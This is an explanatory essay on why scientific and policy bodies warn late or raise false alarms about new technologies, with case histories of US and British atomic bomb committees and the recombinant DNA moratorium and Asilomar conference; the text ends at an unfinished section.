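# Why scientific and policy bodies can be slow to warn about fast-moving technology

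## Who is expected to warn, and two ways to get it wrong

Governments usually turn to assessment bodies for help in judging the dangers of a new technology. These are organisations or panels that judge the state of the evidence for officials or the public, such as national academies, professional societies, intergovernmental panels and health agencies. People trust them largely because they collect the published research, debate it, send drafts to outside critics and publish the conclusions that hold up. This process usually takes months and often years.

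A delay in warning does little harm when a danger grows slowly. When a technology moves faster than a body's procedures, the body may issue a late warning, one that comes too late for action to prevent most of the harm. A body that hurries may instead raise a false alarm about a danger that never arrives or proves much smaller than announced. Precautions against one of these mistakes tend to make the other more likely.

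### The bodies and their remits

The US National Academy of Sciences is a private non-profit organisation whose 1863 charter obliges it to investigate and report "whenever called upon by any department of the government" (quoted by Zimmer, 2026, in a *New York Times* interview). With its sister academies of engineering and medicine it forms the National Academies, which mostly answer requests from Congress, federal agencies and foundations. Their boards can also propose subjects, but each study needs a funder. *Review of Institute of Medicine and National Research Council Recommendations* (Rubin, Myers and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned study of the links between human, animal and environmental health. The academies had scheduled it for 2010, but three years later it still had no funding, so the lack of a report was no evidence about the risks either way.

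Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the academies also decline work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and avoid projects that would require value judgements or look like advocacy. This protects their reputation, but it can also keep them quiet about a two-year-old technology just when a frank account of what isn't known would be most useful. Their presidents can respond faster by issuing a statement in their own names, as they did in July 2025 to "Express Alarm" over a measles outbreak (National Academy of Sciences, *Featured News*).

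Professional societies, the membership organisations of a discipline, can comment without being commissioned to do so. When the US Department of Energy published a sceptical report on climate change in 2025, the American Meteorological Society issued a statement accusing it of selecting data to fit its findings (Zhang, 2025, *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*). Societies can therefore speak early, but they also speak for people whose careers may depend on the technology in question.

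Intergovernmental panels have governments as members. The best known, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses published research but does no research of its own. It is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

Of the bodies expected to warn, health and environmental agencies can act most directly. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for years regulated greenhouse gases based on its 2009 finding that they endanger health. It rescinded this "endangerment finding" in February 2026. These agencies also have slow routine procedures. *Development of rapid guidelines*, a survey of methods, reports that a standard WHO guideline takes six months to two years and a rapid one takes one to three months. For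 NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, it reports 18 to 24 months for a standard guideline and 11 to 13 months for a rapid one.

### How a consensus study works

A consensus study is a report whose findings an appointed committee agrees on, usually after outside review. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* describes the stages. Consensus studies carry far more weight than the academies' workshop summaries, which, as Rubin and colleagues explain, may not contain anything a reader could take for a shared conclusion.

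Staff and the sponsor first write a statement of task, which sets the study's questions, duration and budget. A governing board must approve it and occasionally refuses. This guards against loaded questions from the sponsor and helps keep the committee on topic. But the report will leave out any danger that nobody thought to include in the task, unless the committee petitions to change the task.

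Staff then gather names for a committee of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts. The academy's president approves a provisional list, the public comments on it, and the members declare their interests and discuss them at the first meeting. These steps are meant to keep out people with a financial stake and to stop any one school of thought from dominating the committee. But the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the academies that their failure to disclose members' potential conflicts of interest had put their credibility on "shaky ground" (POGO, 2021).

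The committee hears evidence in open meetings so that outsiders can see what the members heard. It deliberates in private to keep sponsors and politicians from pressuring members as they decide. Any member who disagrees may publish a dissent, which guards against false unanimity.

Outside experts then review the draft, and the committee does not learn who wrote which comment. It must answer the comments in writing but need not accept them, and one or two monitors judge whether the answers are adequate. The National Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence supports the findings, not whether they agree with them. Review catches errors and overreach, but until it is over the committee may not disclose its findings to anyone, however worried its members have become. The report then goes to the sponsor and the public. The sponsor has no chance to suggest changes, so it cannot soften bad news.

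The academies' booklet for new committee members, reproduced in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), gives "six months to two years" as the time a study takes. Insiders have been less optimistic. In *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology about the academies' pandemic work, Robert Groves and three colleagues called three years only "slightly longer" than a single traditional study.

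One recent study took even longer, counting from the request. Congress asked for the study behind the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) in a defence act that became law in January 2021. The committee met in person in March 2023, and the National Academy of Sciences released the report on 21 November 2024, twenty months after that meeting and almost four years after the request. Between the request and the release, chatbots built on large language models went from a research curiosity to a mass product. Part of the discrepancy comes from when the count starts. The academies' flow chart shows a project beginning when the funding arrives, which is well after a legislator has started waiting.

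The National Academies can move faster. In the first month of work on Covid-19, their *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* produced 11 "rapid expert consultations", short papers that go through an accelerated review. A companion network for social science took four to eight weeks to produce each of its own. The format suits narrow questions on which evidence already exists, and it excludes policy recommendations. The academies used it in 2026 to address the effects of AI on cybersecurity (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*). They are also setting up a permanent programme, *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*, to give advice within "weeks to a few months".

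Even a full committee report can be quick. In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its endangerment finding. The academies announced a review on 7 August, in Lowry's *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* (2025), and published 137 pages on 17 September, 41 days later. The committee had considered more than 200 public comments and answered more than a dozen reviewers. It could work this fast because the academies didn't have to wait for a sponsor and climate scientists had already spent decades producing and sifting the evidence. The academies paid for the study themselves, which Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called a departure from their usual practice. Any academy with an endowment could do the same, but a new technology would not have decades of research to review.

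Working quickly can lead to mistakes. *Responsible Innovation and De Jure Standardisation*, a study of how standards bodies work, found that consensus on a technical standard can take three to four years. During the pandemic, one body wrote a specification for public face masks in three weeks and got some of the dimensions wrong. The damage was limited because the specification expired after six months, so the body had to improve it or drop it. The National Academies have no such expiry rule for their reports. They make only minor corrections just after publication, so a mistake in a hurried report stands until someone commissions another.

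### Alarm, reassurance, stated uncertainty and silence

On any given danger, a body can do one of four things. The examples below concern an invented flame retardant.

| Kind | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A public statement that a danger is serious enough to call for action now | "This retardant is probably damaging children's kidneys, and governments should halt its sale." |
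| Reassurance | A public statement that a danger is absent, remote or not urgent | "Families have no reason to worry about this retardant." |
| Stated uncertainty | A public statement of what nobody yet knows, how likely the danger seems, and what would change the judgement | "We do not know whether it harms children; we put the chance at one in ten, and kidney tests on exposed families would move that figure." |
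| Silence | No public statement on a danger within the body's remit | "We have no project on flame retardants at present," says the press office. |

Stated uncertainty is more useful than silence, though the two can seem alike because neither demands action. A parent, an insurer or a regulator can use an estimate like "one in ten" to make decisions. When experts say nothing, people can only guess at the risk, and many will assume the experts have looked and found nothing.

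People can similarly confuse "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm". The first phrase is true of every untested substance, while the second requires a search that would probably have found the harm if it existed. If the retardant injures one child in a thousand and researchers examine 100 exposed children, the chance that they see no injuries is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. Someone who initially thought this danger 10% likely should still think it about 9% likely after that result. If the researchers examine 10,000 children and again find nothing, the probability falls almost to zero, yet a press release could describe both studies as finding "no evidence of harm".

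### When a warning is worth its cost

A simple model gives a first answer to how likely a danger must be before a body should warn about it. Let C be the harm from issuing a warning, including the credibility the body loses if the warning turns out wrong, and let L be the loss the warning prevents if the danger is real. If the danger is real with probability p, warning gains pL − C on average and not warning gains nothing, so the body should warn when p exceeds C/L, the warning threshold. If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2%, far below the level at which a scientist would call anything established.

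The body could also wait until it knows whether the danger is real. If p = 10% and C and L are unchanged, the gain from warning now is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Suppose waiting settles the question but makes a share d of the preventable loss unavoidable. The body then warns only if the danger is real, so the gain is 0.1 × (50(1 − d) − 1) = 4.9 − 5d. Waiting is better than warning now only if d is below 18%.

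The number of months that 18% represents depends on the danger. If the preventable loss shrinks evenly to zero over ten years, 18% of it is gone after about 22 months, roughly the length of one consensus study. If it shrinks to zero over two years, the body has a little more than four months. The same procedure can therefore be prudent for one technology and disastrous for another. The international scientific assessments of AI use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late to act.

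The result is sensitive to C. If C rises to 10, the threshold rises to 20%. An immediate alarm over a 10% danger then loses more than it gains, and waiting is best unless it forfeits 80% or more of the preventable loss. People who defend slow institutions are often, in effect, arguing that C is large, and they have a point. The 2025 climate review concluded that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers ‘Beyond Dispute’* (2025). Before the review appeared, the chair of a House oversight committee had called the decision to undertake it "a blatant partisan act", as Zhang reports. House appropriators, in a separate complaint, had urged agencies to look elsewhere for scientific review. Federal agencies are the academies' main source of money, so such a threat is a real cost.

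A false alarm embarrasses the body that issued it, while the public bears most of the loss from a late warning. If the body is more sensitive to its own embarrassment than to the public's loss, it will set its threshold for warning too high. This is one possible source of understatement bias, the tendency of assessments to be too mild more often than too severe.

The model has limits. Experts disagree about p, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, and about L, especially for harms without precedent. A warning also can't prevent harm if nobody acts on it.

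Studies also rarely give certain answers, which weakens the case for waiting more than one might expect. With the original numbers, if the awaited study never raises a false alarm but would miss a real danger one time in five, a clean result lowers p from 10% to about 2.2%, still above the 2% threshold. The body should warn whatever the study finds, so it gains nothing by waiting.

The model also allows only two choices, warning or staying silent, when a body can instead publish its uncertainty. A hedged statement probably prevents less harm than an alarm, because fewer people act on it. But it does much less damage if the danger proves unreal, and the body can still say more later.

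### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong, though many would object that this is not their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

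Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever must act. Jeffrey pointed out that a single verdict could not serve everyone. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine that might contain live virus needs more assurance than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. If scientists report a probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

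Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, and held that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. More damagingly, Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main case was research on dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, while calling them benign makes it more likely that a danger is missed. Either choice changes the probability that decision-makers receive.

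Douglas seems right about this, but scientists can still follow a modified form of Jeffrey's advice by reporting both the probability and the choices behind it. The academies' rules go some way towards this, since reviewers check that a report states its uncertainties and identifies any conclusion that rests mainly on value judgements. Neil Shubin, who became president of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026, described a similar division of labour when discussing research funding in Issues in Science and Technology's *I Am an Unabashed Optimist About the Long-Term Future of Science*. Shubin said the academies' role was "not to provide a policy" but to provide "what the science says".

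Jeffrey's position does not justify silence, however. Scientists who leave the decision to others owe them a probability, or at least a range, so a body that offers neither advice nor an estimate has followed only half of his argument. An academy that declines a subject because the evidence is insufficient still faces Rudner's question, because evidence too weak to justify a ban may be enough to justify publishing an estimate.

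### Four questions for any case

In hindsight, late warnings often look foolish and false alarms hysterical. Four questions help readers judge a body by what it could have known and done at the time.

1. What did people know, and when did they know it? The evidence that counts is what the body had, or could have had by asking.
2. What did the body say? It may have raised an alarm, offered reassurance, stated its uncertainty or kept silent, and it may have moved from one to another as the months passed.
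3. What would an earlier, hedged warning have cost, in money, in credibility and in measures that later proved needless?
4. What did waiting buy? Delay earns its keep if the evidence that arrived could have changed the decision, and if most of the preventable harm was still preventable when it came.

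## The atomic bomb: official committees and nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, breaks in two and releases energy. If each fission released two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a ship or a bomb. Physicists told the US government about this possibility in March 1939, but the government did not begin an all-out effort until the winter of 1941–42. Nearly all the warnings in between were secret, because those who gave them feared that German physicists would hear a public one, so a handful of officials decided how much evidence was enough to act on.

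### Ten per cent

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed hopes of atomic power as moonshine. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he could not find an element that would sustain one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

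Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside Germany to keep quiet about any neutrons they found. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled asking Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to put this to Enrico Fermi, the Italian Nobel laureate also working there. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and hence of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. Later writers have used the exchange in arguments about AI, for example in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It).

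Fermi and Rabi both accepted the estimate of one in ten. Fermi was describing what an experiment would probably show, and by that standard one chance in ten is fairly remote. Rabi was thinking about what to do, and 10% is well above any sensible warning threshold for a danger of that size. But Rabi's comparison overlooks that Fermi's figure was only for a chain reaction, and a bomb needed several more things to go right. If there was a one in ten chance that they all would, the chance of a bomb was 1%. Rabi's point probably still holds, because what Szilard wanted at that stage took so little money and time. He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn needed one afternoon to detect the neutrons.

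According to Szilard, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the danger until someone showed it was real, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and preparing for it until someone ruled it out. Fermi's rule spares scientists from having to retract claims and keeps weak claims out of the literature, while Szilard's protects the people who would suffer if a weak claim were true. However, nobody could follow Szilard's rule for every danger with a one in ten chance, and it becomes harder to defend as the precautions become more expensive.

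This account comes only from Szilard, who recorded it around 1960, two decades after the conversation and several years after Fermi's death. His editors called the comments "highly personal". He also remembered that nothing came of Fermi's visit to the Navy in March 1939, but *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) records that the Navy contributed $1,500 to Fermi's research. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, mentions only an expression of interest. Letters from July 1939 document a later quarrel about how fast to work, so the disagreement is better supported than the wording of the "Nuts!" conversation.

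Fermi also had some reason to be cautious. That spring he, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested a mixture of uranium and water, and the results inclined them to think it would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek then pointed out that they were wrong, because the water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less of it the uranium would absorb more.

### A letter, a committee and $6,000

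In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite would work much better than water. Fermi was unenthusiastic about Szilard's plan for a crash programme, the head of Columbia's physics department thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn, and a Navy adviser wrote that the Navy had almost no way to pay for such work. Szilard therefore drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt warning of atomic bombs and urging the government to secure uranium, and Albert Einstein signed it. The letter was dated 2 August, but Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, did not deliver it until 11 October, almost six weeks after war began in Europe.

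Roosevelt responded quickly. The warning had taken ten weeks to reach him, but his new Advisory Committee on Uranium met only ten days later, on 21 October. However, its three members were officials with other jobs. Lyman Briggs ran the National Bureau of Standards, and the other two were ordnance officers from the Army and the Navy. In Szilard's account, the Army officer explained at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that perhaps the Army's budget should then be cut, and the officer told him he could have his money.

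The committee's report of 1 November 1939 mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. But Briggs did not report the transfer of the first $6,000 until 20 February 1940. Szilard called it incredible that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

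When the committee met again in late April 1940, its members had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They agreed that work should go faster, but made no definite recommendation because Fermi's measurements on graphite would soon be ready. This wait was defensible. The encouraging result came within weeks, and on 15 June a group of physicists advised spending about $140,000. The next delay is harder to defend, since the first contract, for $40,000, was not signed until 8 November.

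Szilard remembered Briggs telling the physicists in June that he would dissolve their group. Briggs reportedly explained that Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars and the chain reaction failed, and that it would then be awkward to have relied on advisers who were not "American citizens of long standing". He had also tried to keep Szilard and Fermi out of the April meeting on grounds of secrecy, although the committee was relying on their figures. If Szilard's account is right, fears of embarrassment and leaks were cutting the committee off from the people who knew most.

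By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000. Smyth points out that the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. The difference was reasonable given what the committee knew, because radar was already useful and many physicists doubted that anyone could build a uranium bomb in time for the war.

### Why a bomb looked impossible, and what changed

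The doubts had a real basis in physics. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons but doesn't split often enough to sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7% uranium-235, which splits readily. Slowing the neutrons with graphite makes the uranium-235 much more likely to absorb them, which is how Fermi hoped to get a chain reaction. But a reaction that depends on slow neutrons is too slow for a bomb. Within about a ten-thousandth of a second, the uranium heats up, bursts its container and expands, which stops the reaction after it has released no more energy than an ordinary explosive would.

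A bomb would therefore need nearly pure uranium-235. The two kinds of uranium behave alike chemically, so they could be separated only by their slight difference in mass, and nobody had done this on a large scale with a heavy element. Officials in 1940 had good reasons to be sceptical of a nuclear weapon in the near future, which, as Reed puts it, looked more like science fiction than engineering.

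The difficulty of the separation depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts that Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, had published a formula in 1939 for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but had not put numbers into it. Around February 1940 his colleague Otto Frisch asked what would happen with pure uranium-235. Both were refugees whom Britain classed as enemy aliens, but the authorities let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar.

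The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* took the critical radius to be 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The estimated distance was 2.6 centimetres, which gives a radius of 2.1 centimetres. At the assumed density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere that size weighs (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15, or roughly 600 grams. Because fast neutrons would drive the reaction, it would grow in billionths of a second and release much of its energy before the metal flew apart.

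Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that they had not confirmed the critical size by experiment, and they proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 at once to test it. They also explained that Britain could not wait for proof that Germany had the bomb, because separation would take months at best and by then it would be too late to start.

The estimate was far too low. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the true figure for a bare sphere as 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times larger. Frisch and Peierls had assumed a fission cross-section, a measure of how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus, about eight times too big. In their formula the mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so halving the cross-section multiplies the mass by eight. Other errors partly cancelled this one. According to *Revisiting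 the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), the analysis was still fundamentally sound, and a bomber could carry 46 kilograms. But the error may have helped get the proposal taken seriously, because it made a bomb seem much quicker to produce. At the 100 grams a day described in the memorandum, a plant would take six days to produce 600 grams and fifteen months to produce 46 kilograms.

The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a panel of physicists, to examine the idea. One member, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that the assumed cross-section was far larger than an American measurement implied, and had his laboratory in Liverpool measure it again. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 it had concluded that a bomb was practicable, and estimated that one would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode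 with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It also concluded that the material could be ready by the end of 1943.

The committee also noted that nobody could test the bomb's main principle on a small scale, since even the smallest possible bomb would need an expensive plant. Officials who insisted on a demonstration would have had to pay for most of the project first. Measuring the cross-section was much cheaper, and the British had used their year to do it.

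The American committee had started earlier but had concentrated on whether natural uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. In autumn 1941 Fermi reported a multiplication factor, the number of new neutrons per original neutron, of about 0.87. A sustained reaction needed at least 1. His result was a good reason to doubt a reactor, but not a bomb of pure uranium-235, which needed no reactor. Even excellent physicists could stay confused about how much uranium-235 a bomb required. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, gave figures from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016). When he heard about Hiroshima, he did not believe it because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235.

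### The report in the safe

The British sent the MAUD Committee's minutes and reports to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham physicist who had hired Peierls, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. He visited Briggs and learned that he had not shown the reports to his committee. The Nuclear Museum quotes Oliphant as saying that this "inarticulate and unimpressive" man had "put the reports in his safe". Oliphant then went to see Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, and other American physicists.

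This story comes mostly from Oliphant. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had taken charge of government war research in June 1940, received a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941 through a liaison office in London, so Briggs had not kept it from the man who mattered most. Briggs was also open to some scrutiny. Smyth credits him with asking for an outside review that spring, though Reed says Bush sought one because of complaints about the committee's pace.

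Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for the review in April 1941, and a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported quickly, on 17 May. The committee thought fission was unlikely to have military importance within two years and wrote mainly about producing power. A July report added that plutonium, a new element that a reactor could make from uranium-238, also underwent fission. According to OSTI, Bush then asked Compton specifically about critical mass and destructive power. In its report of 6 November, the committee judged a fission bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

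New measurements helped the academy reach its third report's conclusion, as did a direct question about a bomb. The academy could report in weeks, but its first two reports had dealt mostly with other matters. Compton's committee had not seen the MAUD report, so its agreement was independent evidence that a bomb was feasible. The committee estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and attributed the wide range mainly to uncertainty about the cross-section. The true figure falls within that range. The committee expected bombs in three or four years, and the bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months later. It estimated the cost at $80 million to $130 million, far below the nearly $2 billion the project eventually cost.

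Bush had already briefed Roosevelt on the British findings on 9 October. He announced the expanded programme to the uranium committee on 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, and in June 1942 the Army began taking over what became the Manhattan Project. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The government had committed itself to the programme about a year before anyone showed that such a reaction was possible, which was roughly what Szilard had meant by being conservative.

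### What the delay changed

Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. Stoff, in *The “Einstein Letter”*, calls it a tipping point. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that much would have changed without it, because the committee it led to had concluded by early 1941 that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. In his view, the push to build one came from Britain, and without that push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. Wellerstein has the better case, because the letter led to a committee and the purchase of some graphite, while the large sums followed the MAUD report and the academy's third review.

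If an all-out effort had begun with the Frisch–Peierls memorandum in March 1940 and taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a bomb around the end of 1943. That date is surely too optimistic, because nobody had made plutonium by then, and Smyth doubted that the United States would have accepted such spending before the threat of war felt close.

Szilard feared a German bomb, but Germany never built one. It had a uranium programme from April 1939, but its army cut the funding in December 1941, and in June 1942 Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. The warnings were right about the physics but overestimated the German threat. Washington's slowness therefore did not cause the disaster it risked, but that is a poor defence of its pace, because officials could not have known in 1940 that Germany would fail.

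The scientists who gave early warnings about the bomb urged governments to support work on it, so the case does not show that early warnings lead to restraint. Szilard and Einstein wanted the government to support the research before Germany got ahead. Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because it would kill so many civilians, but still urged Britain to make one as a counter-threat. Szilard later tried to prevent the use of atomic bombs, but at this stage he wanted physicists to continue their research and withhold their publications. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join a voluntary ban on publication in 1939, and American journals began holding back papers in 1940. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation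 that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take fission seriously.

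## Recombinant DNA: scientists who warned early, 1973 to 1980

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut a gene out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, often a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry). They then put the combined molecule into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. By the summer of 1973, biologists could do this with DNA from almost any two species. Some feared that genes from a tumour virus would end up in *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread a cause of cancer that nobody would notice for years.

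The biologists gave up certain experiments and announced the decision in journals, whereas Szilard had asked physicists in 1939 only to withhold their results. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a report from the period, scientists had not tried such self-policing between the two episodes.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan through one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues, found that he could not rule out a danger to his staff, and shelved the part of the work that troubled them.

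Some evidence about SV40's effects on people already existed, because the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, describes a meeting that Berg organised in January 1973. Experts there heard that data on several million vaccine recipients suggested no change in cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus, but it didn't show what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

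Meanwhile a newly isolated enzyme was making the experiments easier. It cut DNA so that the ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer, one of its discoverers, described what it could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973. Two listeners then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The discussion lasted about half an hour on the final morning, and a majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Söll (1973) wrote to the academy's president that some of the hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a study committee.

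Their letter was dated 17 July 1973. The academy passed it to a new life sciences division, which asked Singer who should lead the study. She named Berg. One official replied that he was as concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Berg's group first met on 17 April 1974, nine months after the letter, but it settled its main recommendations in a day and published them three months later.

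In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually called the Berg letter, Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group also asked colleagues to think hard before inserting other animal DNA, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

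The letter raised an alarm and called for immediate action, but it was also frank about its uncertainty. Its signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would postpone worthwhile research. They could agree that the danger justified a delay without agreeing on how likely it was.

### Why the academy could act within a year

The technique was new enough that only a few groups were using it, and several of the people who would have to stop were among those asking for the pause. Their involvement was partly luck. Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids with Boyer, had threatened to write his own letter when he learned that no plasmid experts had attended the April meeting. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer and two others from Stanford signed as well.

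The request also left most of molecular biology alone, and it would lapse once scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. Researchers could accept a delay of some months more easily than a ban, and nobody had to create a new agency to supervise it.

The request was easier to enforce because the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold its grants. French grant reviewers imposed a similar pause in the summer of 1974. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium.

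The academy also took shortcuts. Berg picked the members himself, and they became a formal academy committee only in late May 1974, after making their main decisions. Philip Handler, the academy's president, insisted on the formal status so that the report would not look like a private letter. This arrangement gave the group the academy's authority without most of the delay of a consensus study, but almost everyone judging the danger came from the field that had created it.

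### Matching the precautions to the experiment

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. By then few wanted to prolong the pause, and they argued mainly about the conditions for ending it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed what became known as biological containment. Scientists would use bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could barely survive outside the laboratory, rather than rely on sealed rooms alone.

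*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, with stronger barriers for experiments that had a greater suspected risk.

| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Ordinary hospital-laboratory practice: no eating, laboratory coats, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
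| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses, birds and mammals, especially primates |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with disease-causing organisms, such as adding drug resistance to the most virulent |

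Berg and colleagues wanted a few experiments deferred, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They ranked mammalian DNA high in risk because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This was a reasonable guess, but nobody had measured the risk, and they admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They expected to revise the risk levels up or down as evidence came in.

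The agreement was hasty. The organisers wrote their draft overnight, handed it out on the last morning and had to finish by noon. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, both of whom had signed the Berg letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who thought little of the proceedings, told Fredrickson he voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

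The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the next day. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, renamed the physical containment levels P1 to P4 and added three grades of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria of which no more than about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

### How the estimated risk fell

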